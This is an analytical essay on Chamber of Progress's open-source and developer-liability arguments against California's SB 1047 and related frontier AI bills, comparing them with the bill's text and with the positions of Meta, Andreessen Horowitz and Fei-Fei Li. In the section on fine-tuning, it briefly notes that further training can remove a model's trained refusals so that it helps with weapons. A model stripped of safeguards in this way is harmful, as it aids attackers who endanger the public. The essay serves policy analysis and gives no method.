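# Adam Kovacevich's open-source and developer-liability arguments against frontier AI bills

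## Who Adam Kovacevich is and what the argument says

Adam Kovacevich is an American technology lobbyist and the founder and chief executive of Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by technology companies. The group opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, then New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53. All three state bills concerned frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Part of the group's case concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. It argues that if the law holds developers liable for what others do with such models, developers will stop releasing them, and the academics and small companies that build on them will lose out.

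This argument is more clearly Chamber of Progress's than Kovacevich's. The group's known letters on the subject are signed by the group or by its staff, and Kovacevich uses other arguments in what he has signed himself on AI regulation.

### Kovacevich, Chamber of Progress and its funders

Kovacevich started out in Democratic politics, as spokesman for the California congressman Cal Dooley and as an aide to Senator Joe Lieberman. He worked at Google from 2007 to 2019, where he led a 15-person team for US policy strategy and external affairs, according to *Adam Kovacevich* (Frost and Lagana, 2022), an interview for the magazine of the advisory firm Brunswick. He then headed government relations for North America and Asia-Pacific at Lime, which rents electric scooters.

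Chamber of Progress launched publicly in March 2021 with backing from thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Facebook, Uber and Twitter. In Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021), Kovacevich said the companies would fund the group but would not sit on its board or vote on its policies. In *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), a press release against SB 1047, Chamber of Progress calls itself "center-left" and still says its corporate partners have no vote on or veto over its positions. The same wording appears in National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress*, a profile on a legal news site.

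The partners have changed since the launch. Meta, Facebook's parent company, left in 2024, according to a Bloomberg article by Emily Birnbaum. The article was reprinted by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group hostile to the large technology companies. Birnbaum named Apple and Google as members in July 2025. The evidence for Amazon is older, from October 2022, when Frost and Lagana published their interview and Amazon was still a partner. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was a partner by July 2026, according to Revolving Door Project's *Marc Andreessen*, a critical profile of the firm's co-founder by a group that tracks corporate influence on government. Birnbaum gave only the year of Meta's departure, so it is unclear whether Meta was still paying while Chamber of Progress lobbied against SB 1047.

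Partners without votes or vetoes have one obvious way to exert influence, which is to stop paying. Meta left during a fight over who should check children's ages online. Meta wanted the app stores to do it, while Apple and Google wanted the individual apps to do it. After Meta left, Birnbaum wrote, Chamber of Progress grew more aggressive against all age verification bills. That is equally consistent with a group following its remaining funders and with one that had disliked such bills all along and lost a member over them. Henry Burke is harsher in Revolving Door Project's *Silicon Valley’s Not-So Subtle Influence Peddler Wants Attention* (2024), calling Kovacevich "tech's voice to partisan Democrats" and doubting his sincerity, though he gives no instance of a partner dictating a position.

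Open weights are a poor test of Chamber of Progress's independence because the companies in question agree about them. Amazon, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 industry letter against premature restrictions on open models. Chamber of Progress did not sign it.

### Open weights and fine-tuning

An AI model of this kind is a set of files holding billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts in training until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run it. A company that keeps the weights private instead sells access through its own servers, so it can log each request, filter the answers, close a customer's account, and change or withdraw the model overnight. *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute,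 makes the same distinction between closed models, which stay under company control, and open ones, which developers can freely modify and share.

Publishing the weights ends that control. Each copy runs on somebody else's hardware, and the developer may receive no record of its use. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer can enforce it only after finding the offender. The developer also cannot recall a flawed model, because deleting the original files leaves every downloaded copy in place. Companies that favour openness concede this. In a letter that Microsoft published, the signatories wrote that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

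Fine-tuning makes it easy to produce modified versions of a model. It means training a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes. Someone else can use the same technique to remove the refusals the developer trained into the model, so that it answers requests for help with a weapon.

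People in this debate mostly say "open source" when they mean open weights. Strictly speaking, open-source software comes with its source code, but many developers who publish weights don't release their training code and data.

### The argument step by step

Put in order, the argument has five steps:

1. A developer cannot foresee or control everything that others will do with a model once its weights are public.
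2. Liability for those uses is a cost that the developer cannot limit.
3. Open release earns little direct revenue to cover that cost.
4. Developers therefore withhold their weights.
5. Researchers and startups lose access to models they could have studied and built on.

Critics of SB 1047 stated most of these steps in 2024, often more fully than Chamber of Progress did. *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), a post from the AI lab Answer.AI, compares AI models to word processors, calculators and web browsers, whose makers cannot ensure that nobody ever uses them to do harm. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *California AI Bill is Wrongheaded and Threatens American Innovation* objects to liability for scenarios that developers "cannot foresee or predict".

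They are plainly right about control, but their argument about foresight is more doubtful. A developer cannot know who will misuse its model, but it can test before release whether the model gives real help with, say, a cyberattack. The comparison with a calculator also depends on how much the model adds to what a wrongdoer could do without it.

Whether the cost is unlimited depends on which harms the law covers, who shares the blame with the developer, and whether careful precautions are a defence. Whether the claim about revenue holds depends on the developer. Miller (2024), in *Controversial California AI safety bill raises concerns about future of open-source products*, reported the complaint that SB 1047 burdened open-source developers who seek no profit and cannot control what users do. That description fits a university laboratory or a group of volunteers better than a large company,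 which may gain indirectly from a free release by selling hosting for the model or by undercutting a rival that charges for access.

The claim that developers would withhold weights is a prediction. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, opponents mainly feared that companies like Meta would close their models, leaving nothing for startups that cannot afford to train their own. Brooks (2024), in *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, warned that fewer open releases would hurt independent researchers as well as small businesses. Ben Brooks was then head of public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion, so he was also defending his employer's interests. Still, researchers need weights for some work that hosted services rarely allow, such as examining a model's internal computations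 or repeating an experiment years later on exactly the same version. Nobody can recall a published model, so researchers would keep the ones they have, and any loss would be of later, more capable models.

### A worked example

An invented example shows when the argument succeeds and when it fails. Suppose that releasing a model's weights would bring its developer $20 million and everyone else $500 million. Suppose also that one kind of misuse would do $5 billion of damage. If the probability of that misuse is 1 per cent, the expected harm (probability times damage) is $50 million. If the probability is 12 per cent, the expected harm is $600 million. "Full liability" means that the developer pays for all of it. A release then has these results:

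| Expected harm | Developer, no liability | Developer, full liability | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | +$20 million | −$30 million | +$470 million |
| $600 million | +$20 million | −$580 million | −$80 million |

Under full liability, the developer withholds the model at both 1 per cent and 12 per cent. Society loses a net benefit of $470 million in the first case and avoids a net loss of $80 million in the second. Without liability, the developer releases the model in both cases, because it gains $20 million whatever happens to others.

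More generally, let *R* be the developer's gain, *B* everyone else's gain, *H* the expected harm, and *s* the share of that harm which the developer must pay for. The developer releases the model when *sH* < *R*, but release is worthwhile when *H* < *R* + *B*. Full liability (*s* = 1) blocks every release whose expected harm is between $20 million and $520 million, though all of these are worthwhile. The two conditions match only when *s* = *R*/(*R* + *B*), here 20/520, or just under 4 per cent. At that share, the developer would expect to pay about $1.9 million in the safer case and $23 million in the more dangerous one, and would make the right choice in both. No legislature could set this share in practice, because *B* and *H* are uncertain and differ from model to model. But open release is a special case because full liability stops more good releases when developers capture a smaller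 part of their models' value.

Two people can accept all five steps and still disagree about the law if one puts the probability at 1 per cent and the other at 12. *H* should count only the harm that the release adds. Todd O'Boyle, then Chamber of Progress's senior director for technology policy, argued for considering this marginal risk in *Department of Justice, Workshop on Promoting Competition in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a letter to the department's Antitrust Division. If existing tools would have led to $560 million of the $600 million in harm anyway, the release adds only $40 million and is well worth making.

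The result also changes under a rule of reasonable care, under which a developer that takes the precautions a reasonable person would take does not pay for the harm that remains. If such precautions cost $5 million in the safer case and cut the expected harm from $50 million to $30 million, full liability would cost the developer $35 million including the precautions, and it would withhold the model. Under reasonable care, it spends $5 million, keeps $15 million and releases the model. The same rule can also lead to a release that does more harm than good. If $5 million of precautions cut the expected harm only from $600 million to $560 million, then unless a court finds that releasing such a model was itself careless, the careful developer still releases it and everyone together is $45 million worse off.

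The developer's wealth matters as well. A company with $100 million in assets can lose no more than that, however large the damage. At a 12 per cent risk its expected payment is $12 million, which is less than the $20 million it stands to gain, so it releases the dangerous model. A company that could pay the whole $5 billion would hold back even the safer one. This sits awkwardly with the claim that liability bears hardest on small developers, at least where the harm is rare and enormous. (A small company may still dread a lawsuit that would end it, and the legal fees that come before any judgment.)

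The table also sets the value of a model whose weights are withheld at zero. If the developer instead offered the model through its own servers, still earned $20 million, gave the public $300 million of value and reduced the expected harm to $5 million, the net benefit would be $315 million. Withholding the weights would then cost $155 million in the safer case, instead of $470 million.

### What Kovacevich has said in his own name

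Web and news searches for Kovacevich's name found no article, interview or post in which he makes the open-source argument himself. He comments on politics constantly, so he may have made it somewhere, but no evidence found so far supports attributing it to him.

The closest example is a March 2025 op-ed in Cardinal News, a Virginia news site, in which he urged Governor Glenn Youngkin to veto the state's HB 2094. The bill aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems. According to the Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk* (2025), it would have required companies that build or use such systems to assess their impact and manage the risks, with civil penalties of up to $10,000 per offence and 45 days to correct a violation. Youngkin vetoed it later that month.

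Kovacevich's main objection was the cost of compliance. He wrote that it could cost Virginia's AI businesses and other affected parties $290 million, with further costs at each model update. The estimate came from Chamber of Progress itself, and he did not explain how the group had reached it. He thought Nvidia or Google might hardly notice the expense, but that it could devastate startups. He also argued that Virginia should strengthen and enforce its existing civil rights laws, which cover bias both online and offline. He expected that the bill would probably be struck down in court, and noted that Colorado lawmakers were already considering backing away from a similar law.

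He did not mention open source in the op-ed. Both arguments involve a worry about startups, but the mechanism is different. HB 2094 would have imposed paperwork and risk-management costs on companies for systems they built or used themselves, whereas the open-source argument concerns harm that third parties do with a model after its developer has released it. A person could accept the whole op-ed and have no view on the open-source argument.

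The open-source argument comes from Kovacevich's organisation, Chamber of Progress. Its letter to the Justice Department maintained that open-source models give researchers and developers a base to build on, and that heavy licensing, audits and penalties would shut out smaller firms. O'Boyle, who signed the letter, added that the prospect of civil penalties deters venture capitalists. His evidence was a 2019 study of investment under the liability rules for online intermediaries, such as sites that host other people's posts, which are quite different from AI models. His example of industry helping researchers was Anthropic's Claude, a closed model that they reach through the company's servers. That weakens the claim that research depends on open weights, though this kind of access doesn't help researchers who need to look inside the model.

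Chamber of Progress raised developers' liability for other people's misuse on its campaign page *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. The group quoted Jon Askonas, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, who warned that open-source developers would assume "indefinite liability" for adversarial retraining of their models. O'Boyle did not discuss this liability.

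## California's SB 1047: the claims and the bill's text

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the Legislature passed it at the end of August. In between, Wiener and the committees that heard the bill rewrote much of it. Chamber of Progress attacked it in a letter in March, on an undated campaign page and in a joint letter in August. Some of its objections were wrong from the start, and others were accurate when made but no longer applied by the end of the summer.

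### The March letter

In a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee dated 11 March and signed by Todd O'Boyle, Chamber of Progress (2024) complained that the bill regulated developers instead of the people who misuse models. Developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm", including harm by third parties. O'Boyle called this "third-party, after-the-fact liability" and thought it would halt the development of covered models. He also wanted an abundance of frontier models, "open and closed alike", but wrote nothing else about open weights. He praised California's universities as an asset to the state's economy but made no claim about academic research.

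O'Boyle was writing about the bill as introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The first amendments came nine days later, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). The original text covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations in 2024, and any model of similar performance, whatever it cost. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A developer that made this determination had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury.

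O'Boyle was right that other people's changes to a model counted. The bill treated a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out, and set no limit on how much fine-tuning they could do. That test is hard for a developer of open weights to meet, because the developer cannot stop anyone from fine-tuning the model. O'Boyle also had reason to doubt that a developer could make the determination before training, when nobody yet knows what the model can do.

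A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but it needed security measures, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol, and it had to test the model after training. It could then release the model with "reasonable safeguards", unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

The bill also limited the harms it covered to mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, crimes by a model acting autonomously that did as much damage, and other threats of comparable severity. The harm also had to be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. This requirement is close to the marginal-risk test that O'Boyle recommended to the Justice Department the same year.

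Another of his objections works against the open-source argument. He complained that the bill favoured "derivative models" (copies and modified versions of existing models) over new ones, and so protected the largest companies. The bill did place its duties on whoever trained the original model, but this also left startups and academics free to fine-tune a released model without taking on duties themselves.

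### Perjury and the Mustang

Chamber of Progress said on its campaign page that anyone developing a covered model must affirm that the model "does not have a hazardous capability" and will not come close to having one. The wording matches a later draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, but the group left out an important part. The draft asked whether the developer could "provide reasonable assurance" that this was true. It also made the step optional, as a way to qualify for a "limited duty exemption".

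The group correctly reported that the bill had a perjury clause and that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California. It also mentioned, dismissively, Wiener's reply that the bill did not threaten prison. A developer who lied in the certificate could have gone to prison. But perjury in California means wilfully stating as true something one knows to be false, so an honest developer whose model was later misused would not have committed it. The group's warning that developers could face charges for failing to imagine every misuse has little basis in the bill's text.

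The group illustrated the danger by quoting Dean Ball, a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. Ball imagined a hacker with poor English who attacks a wastewater plant. The hacker writes all the malicious code himself but has a chatbot write the email that tricks staff into giving up their passwords. Ball wrote that investigating the chatbot's developer for perjury would be like prosecuting Ford because a bank robber used a Mustang.

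The comparison is fair for an ordinary ability such as writing a polite email. But because the ability is ordinary, Ball's case probably fell outside the bill. Many smaller models could have written the email, so the attack would not have been significantly harder without a covered model. The final text excluded the case more clearly, because it counted a cyberattack only if a model carried it out or gave precise instructions for it. Ball's argument would be harder to defend if a model found the flaw in the plant's software and wrote the code to exploit it.

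### What the amendments changed

In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed removing the limited duty exemption. Its analysts defended the bill as "not onerous", pointing out that by then it covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and that its risk assessments resembled what developers already claimed to do.

Wiener made further amendments in August, after talks with industry, academics and open-source developers, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, a supporter's reading of the amended bill, lists the main ones. Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with reasonable care, dropped the perjury penalty, and set a $10 million minimum below which a fine-tuner would not become responsible for the result. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure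 Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the version that went to the governor, differed from the original as follows:

| | As introduced, February 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance; no minimum cost | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million |
| Main duty before release | Certify the model as safe, or use reasonable safeguards and leave no unreasonable risk | Take reasonable care and leave no unreasonable risk |
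| False certification | Perjury | No perjury clause |
| Fine-tuned copies | Fine-tuner never takes over the duties | Fine-tuner takes over at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, if the cost also exceeds $10 million |
| Shutdown | Copies in the "custody, control, or possession of a person" | Copies that the developer controls |
| Attorney General's penalty | Up to 10% of development cost without labour (30% for repeat violations), even without harm | Up to 10% of computing cost (30% for repeat violations), only after harm or an imminent threat |

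The shutdown duty worried open-source developers because they cannot shut down a model running on someone else's computer. The bill's original wording did not make clear whose control counted. In June the Assembly committee's analysts assured the open-source community that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch". Their summary of the text supports this, since it applied the words "controlled by a developer" to copies of a model, modified or not, though not to the original model. The final text removed any doubt by applying those words to the original model as well.

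The final text also narrowed the definition of critical harm. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed. The developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had to cause or materially enable the harm.

That month, Chamber of Progress and seven other groups, including NetChoice (2024), asked Newsom to veto the bill. They accepted that its supporters had made amendments in good faith, but objected, correctly, that the bill still "regulates model development instead of misuse". They were less accurate in suggesting that developers would have to control completely what users did, since reasonable care does not require that. They also feared that a state agency could redefine "covered model", and that nobody could establish the average market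 price of computing power. The agency could change the number of operations but not the $100 million minimum, and developers could make their own reasonable estimate of the cost. A developer close to the threshold might still have been unsure whether the bill covered its model.

The signatories did not mention open-source or open-weight models. On research, they noted that academics opposed the bill and that CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, had been reduced to a feasibility study. Wiener had presented CalCompute as a way for researchers and startups to take part in building large models. By August the bill provided only for a consortium to design the cluster, and only if the state budget funded it.

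### A stranger fine-tunes the model

Suppose a developer spends $120 million training a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, or $1 million per 10²⁴ operations, and then publishes the weights. A stranger spends $2 million fine-tuning the model for hacking and uses it in an attack that does $600 million of damage to a power grid.

Under the February text, neither the $120 million nor the $2 million affects who has duties. The model is covered because of the number of operations used to train it, and the stranger has no duties under the bill. If the developer had certified the model as safe, the dispute would be about whether it had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk. The bill defined this as a risk that another developer of a comparable model, or a body such as the US AI Safety Institute, had already identified. Without a certification, the dispute would be about whether the developer's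 safeguards were reasonable. A developer that lost could owe damages to the victims and a penalty of up to $12 million (if computing was its only cost besides labour). A court could also order it to delete the weights, though the stranger would still have a copy.

Under the final text, the Attorney General would first have to show that the attack was a critical harm, meaning that the model carried it out or gave precise instructions that were not reasonably available elsewhere. The Attorney General would then have to show that the developer had failed to take reasonable care. The court would consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The developer would owe nothing if it had taken reasonable care, but otherwise could again owe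 up to $12 million plus damages. Only the Attorney General could sue under the bill over such an attack, but victims could still sue under existing law.

The bill's final wording doesn't quite say that the original developer would answer for small fine-tunes like this one, though both supporters and opponents assumed it did. It defined a fine-tuned "covered model derivative" as one that took no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost *more* than $10 million. At the prices in this example, that covers fine-tunes costing between $10 million and $30 million, which excludes the stranger's fine-tune. This looks like a drafting error, because the June version had no minimum cost there. The error might not have protected the developer anyway, because the safety protocol still had to address the risks of later fine-tuning, and the Attorney General could argue that the original model had materially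 enabled the attack.

It is harder to say how a developer could meet such a duty, and opponents' best evidence on this comes from the Assembly committee's analysts. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens could begin to change a model's behaviour. Yet under the bill, the original developer would have been responsible for fine-tunes using up to nearly a third of the original computing power. "It is not clear that this is possible," the analysts wrote. Their solution was to let the state adjust the thresholds later.

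The reasonable care standard eased this problem, since a developer no longer had to give assurances about every such fine-tune. But the developer still could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If its own tests showed that $2 million of fine-tuning would turn the model into an effective weapon against power grids, it might have been allowed to offer the model through its own servers, where it could block attackers, but not to publish the weights. The bill deliberately restricted open release to that extent.

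### A university lab fine-tunes the same model

Suppose a university lab spends $50,000 fine-tuning the model to study how it stores medical knowledge. Under the February text, the lab would have no duties because it did not train the original. Under the final text, it would not need to write a safety protocol, hire an auditor or report to the Attorney General, because it spent less than the $10 million minimum for becoming a developer. The bill also voided licence terms that would make the lab pay for the original developer's violations. The lab would still have to take ordinary care in its own work, as it did before the bill.

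The lab could still lose out if the developer decided not to publish its next model. The open-source argument predicts this loss, and exempting the lab would not prevent it. But the bill did not cover the models that labs were using at the time. The Assembly committee's analysts estimated in June 2024 that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power that the bill required for coverage.

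O'Boyle overlooked a clause in the February text that might have directly raised costs for university labs. It required developers selling access to covered models, and operators of large computing clusters, to publish uniform prices, which could have ended academic discounts. By June the bill explicitly allowed cluster operators to offer discounts for academic institutions and non-commercial research, and in August Wiener removed the pricing rules.

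### How much of the liability was new

Section 1714(a) of California's Civil Code already requires people to take ordinary care not to injure others, and the Senate Judiciary Committee cited it in its analysis of the bill. Three days before the veto, the law professor Bryan Choi (2024) argued in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that courts could hear negligence claims against AI developers without waiting for legislation.

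To win such a claim, a victim must show that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. A criminal's part in the harm doesn't automatically excuse the developer. If the crime was foreseeable, a court can ask whether reasonable precautions would have prevented it. But courts sometimes end the case earlier by ruling that there was no duty. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan gives the example of car dealers, who have no duty to check that their customers hold a driving licence. So the Mustang comparison has some support in existing law.

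Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that giving a model away should not affect the developer's liability. He traces the idea of an open-source exception to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from lawsuits. In his view, a giver should take due care even when the gift does the public a great deal of good. Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, compares donated software with donated food and blood. The common law gave donors no special protection, though legislatures later added limited safe harbours. The comparison works best for a model that is itself defective, because tainted food makes people ill without anyone else doing wrong. It fits the attack on the power grid less well, because that harm depended on the stranger's choice to attack.

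Ramakrishnan gives more weight to the benefits of release. He rejects strict liability for misuse, which would make developers pay for harm however careful they had been. One of his examples is a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to steal from a crypto wallet. If the developer had to pay for every such theft while honest students kept most of the benefit, it would make the model teach too little. Full liability blocks worthwhile open releases in the same way, because developers pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit.

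Supporters of strict liability reply that governments can subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would still leave the developer a reason to disable any abilities that might get it sued. He prefers negligence because a court can ask whether a particular release was justified, benefits included. He thinks releasing the weights of a model with strong hacking abilities could sometimes pass this test, if it helped defenders more than attackers. But he calls it indefensible to say that developers should never be liable for misuse. He concedes that legal costs and mistaken verdicts could discourage useful releases even under negligence, and suggests that judges may need to dismiss many such claims early.

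The final bill used the standard Ramakrishnan favours, but the factors it listed for judging reasonable care all concerned the developer's safety work, not the benefits of releasing the model. The list was not exhaustive, so a court could still have weighed those benefits in deciding whether a risk was "unreasonable".

Developers could therefore already be liable for other people's misuse, although O'Boyle's letter implied that SB 1047 created this liability. Mowshowitz overstated the risk in predicting that a careless developer would probably "lose big" under existing law, because a court might find that the developer owed the victims no duty. The bill would have settled that question against developers in cases brought by the Attorney General. It would also have added penalties, let the Attorney General seek a court order before any harm occurred, and required developers to keep records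 that could later show whether they had been careful.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September because it singled out models by cost and size. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

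He did not mention open-source models, academic research or developers' liability for misuse. He worried about curtailing innovation and wanted "severe consequences for bad actors", which is compatible with Chamber of Progress's view that the law should punish those who misuse AI. But he rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve, and his main objection is hard to reconcile with the open-source argument, because a law written to meet it might cover smaller models, including many open-weight ones that SB 1047 did not.

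## How the argument compares with those of Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Fei-Fei Li

Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li all attacked SB 1047 between June and early August 2024. All three gave open models more attention than Chamber of Progress did in its letters. They wrote before Wiener's amendments of 15 August, so it is fairest to test their claims against the bill as amended in June.

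### Meta

Meta had the most direct interest in open weights because it published the weights of its Llama models. People had downloaded the models more than 300 million times by August 2024, according to LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*. Wiener said his bill applied to no existing model, so Meta was concerned about later, larger versions of Llama.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, set out the company's objections in a five-page letter to Wiener in June. Government Technology's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations* reports his complaint about "disproportionate obligations on model developers", who might be held responsible for how others used their technology. Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes his objection to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers".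 LAist reported that Meta predicted developers would release fewer open models for fear of being held responsible for everything others did with them. None of the three outlets quoted the letter on academic research.

Meta's prediction is stronger evidence than the same prediction from a trade group, because Meta itself would have decided whether to release the weights. But a company that opposes a bill also has a strong incentive to exaggerate how it would react.

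Sherman shared Chamber of Progress's objection to making developers responsible for other people's misuse. He also complained that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety testing the bill required. The June text required a developer to identify specific tests that would be "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" against critical harm. Sherman had a point, because experts had not agreed on any such tests, but the bill let developers choose their own. The final version required only a testing procedure in which developers took reasonable care to evaluate the risk.

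Meta said it shared Wiener's goals, but the press reported no specific amendment that the company wanted. Kevin McKinley, its state policy manager, called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Wiener replied to Sherman that the bill did not cover startups or ban open sourcing. That doesn't answer Meta's prediction that developers would choose to keep their weights private.

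### Andreessen Horowitz

Jaikumar Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz (2024), wrote to Wiener on 2 August, after Wiener had called some of the firm's public claims about the bill misleading. Ramaswamy acknowledged the firm's stake, with more than $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI developers, including open-source ones.

Most of his 14-page letter is about startups. He argued that the bill created new civil liability through its safety duties, audits and fines, and by letting courts order a developer to shut down or delete a model. He was right that the fines and court orders were new, but his account of existing law was less convincing. He argued that developers faced limited liability because software contracts usually rule out negligence claims for purely financial loss. But the bill was mainly about deaths and physical destruction.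 People injured in an attack on a power grid usually have no contract with the developer, and their losses are not purely financial.

Ramaswamy's case on open weights was mostly about future guidelines. The bill set up an advisory committee on open-source AI that could issue them, and he expected courts to treat them as evidence of what was reasonable, even if they were not binding. Since the bill already set minimum duties for every covered model, he argued, the guidelines could only add to the burden on open-source developers. He also said the bill contained no protection for open source, though elsewhere in the letter he acknowledged that the shutdown duty did not cover derivatives outside the developer's control.

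Ramaswamy's most serious mistake was to claim that "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it" would be subject to the law, including startups that build on open models. The June text placed the duties on developers, and a company that fine-tuned a covered model counted as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to do so. Ramaswamy pointed to three existing models above that threshold as a sign of how quickly the law would spread, but the threshold applied only to fine-tuning. A model trained from scratch had to exceed 10²⁶ operations. He also wrote that startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, citing the sums they had raised from investors. The bill counted only the cost of the computing power used to train a single model.

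Ramaswamy made no claim about academic research. He came closest to Chamber of Progress in arguing that the law should penalise bad conduct instead of targeting the technology. He noted that federal law already made it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. He asked Wiener to reconsider the perjury clause but proposed no other specific changes. Wiener dropped the clause two weeks later, in amendments that he said took account of concerns from the AI company Anthropic.

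Another partner at the firm, Anjney Midha, compared the bill to making carmakers pay for every accident caused by a driver who had modified the car. The comparison has some basis, because the original developer would have kept duties for many modified copies, but the bill covered only catastrophes. The bill also worried people it did not cover. Carlos Gaitan, who runs a small company that makes AI weather forecasts, told reporters that he would be liable if an arsonist used one of his forecasts to start a fire. He accepted that the bill did not yet cover his company, and such a fire would be very different from the harms it listed. But developers act on what they believe the law to be, so if the bill had passed, opponents' descriptions of it might have caused some of the chilling effect they predicted.

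### Fei-Fei Li

Li, co-director of Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, centred her case on academic research. In a Fortune op-ed on 6 August, Li (2024) warned of a "death knell to academic AI". She wrote that computer science students learn by studying open-weight models, and that universities already have far less data and computing power than the large companies.

On liability, Li wrote that after any misuse the bill "holds liable the party responsible and the original developer", and that developers cannot predict every use of a model. Her account of the bill was too broad. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill did not require developers to predict every use. It required them to put reasonable safeguards in place against a short list of critical harms.

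Li was also unconvincing on how the bill would hurt universities. She blamed a "kill switch", fearing that people would stop building on models that somebody might later delete. But the June text did not require developers to shut down copies outside their control. It is more plausible that universities would suffer because companies withheld later models, as Meta predicted. Li came close to this when she wrote that developers would "pull back and act defensively", but she did not mention them withholding weights. Her op-ed and Meta's published remarks each give only part of the argument that liability would lead to lost research.

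She also warned that the bill would cover universities themselves if governments moved more AI investment into the public sector. It would cover a university only if the university spent more than $100 million on computing power for one model. Li did not explain why a model of that size would be less dangerous in a university's hands. She called for more public investment in AI but did not mention the bill's plans for CalCompute.

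Li wrote that she was "not anti-AI governance" and offered to work with Wiener on better legislation. She also complained that SB 1047 did nothing about bias or deepfakes. Kovacevich, by contrast, opposed Virginia's bill on algorithmic discrimination the following year.

Not all academics agreed with Li. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2024) defended SB 1047 in Fortune nine days later and expected it to encourage research on AI safety. Russell Wald, the deputy director of Li's institute, still opposed the bill after the August amendments. He told the Los Angeles Times that the changes were "more about optics than substance" and did little for academic institutions or open-source communities. Both could be right, since the bill might have encouraged safety research while making it harder for academics to get new open models.

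Fortune described Li only as a computer scientist, but she had also co-founded World Labs, a startup that builds models of three-dimensional worlds. On 13 September, five weeks after the op-ed, World Labs announced that it had raised $230 million. Andreessen Horowitz was one of three lead investors, according to Reuters' *'AI godmother' Fei-Fei Li raises $230 million to launch AI startup* (2024).

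Two of the firm's partners, Casado and Wang (2024), confirmed the investment that day in *What's In a World?*. They wrote that Li had approached them in 2023 and had advised the firm on AI many times. Martin Casado was also working part-time from World Labs' offices. They did not say when they had invested, but the relationship began before the op-ed, and readers should have been told about World Labs. Li also had her own interest in the bill, since a company with $230 million could conceivably train a model large enough for it to cover. None of this shows that Andreessen Horowitz influenced what she wrote, since a Stanford professor could worry about universities' access to models without an investor's encouragement.

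### Critics who supported the bill's goals

Three organisations that build or host open models raised some of the same objections while supporting the bill's aims. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a non-profit lab that trains open models, and Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish them. In a letter of 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) called themselves "strong proponents of effective AI regulation" and praised CalCompute. But they thought parts of the bill would directly harm researchers, academics and small businesses that depend on open-source technology.

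They asked Wiener to define "reasonable assurance" more precisely, and to reconsider whether developers could identify tests that would give such assurance about modified copies. They wanted the proposed state regulator to update its thresholds regularly and after consultation. They also thought the bill's definition of an open-source model was too narrow, because many developers release models with some restrictions on their use.

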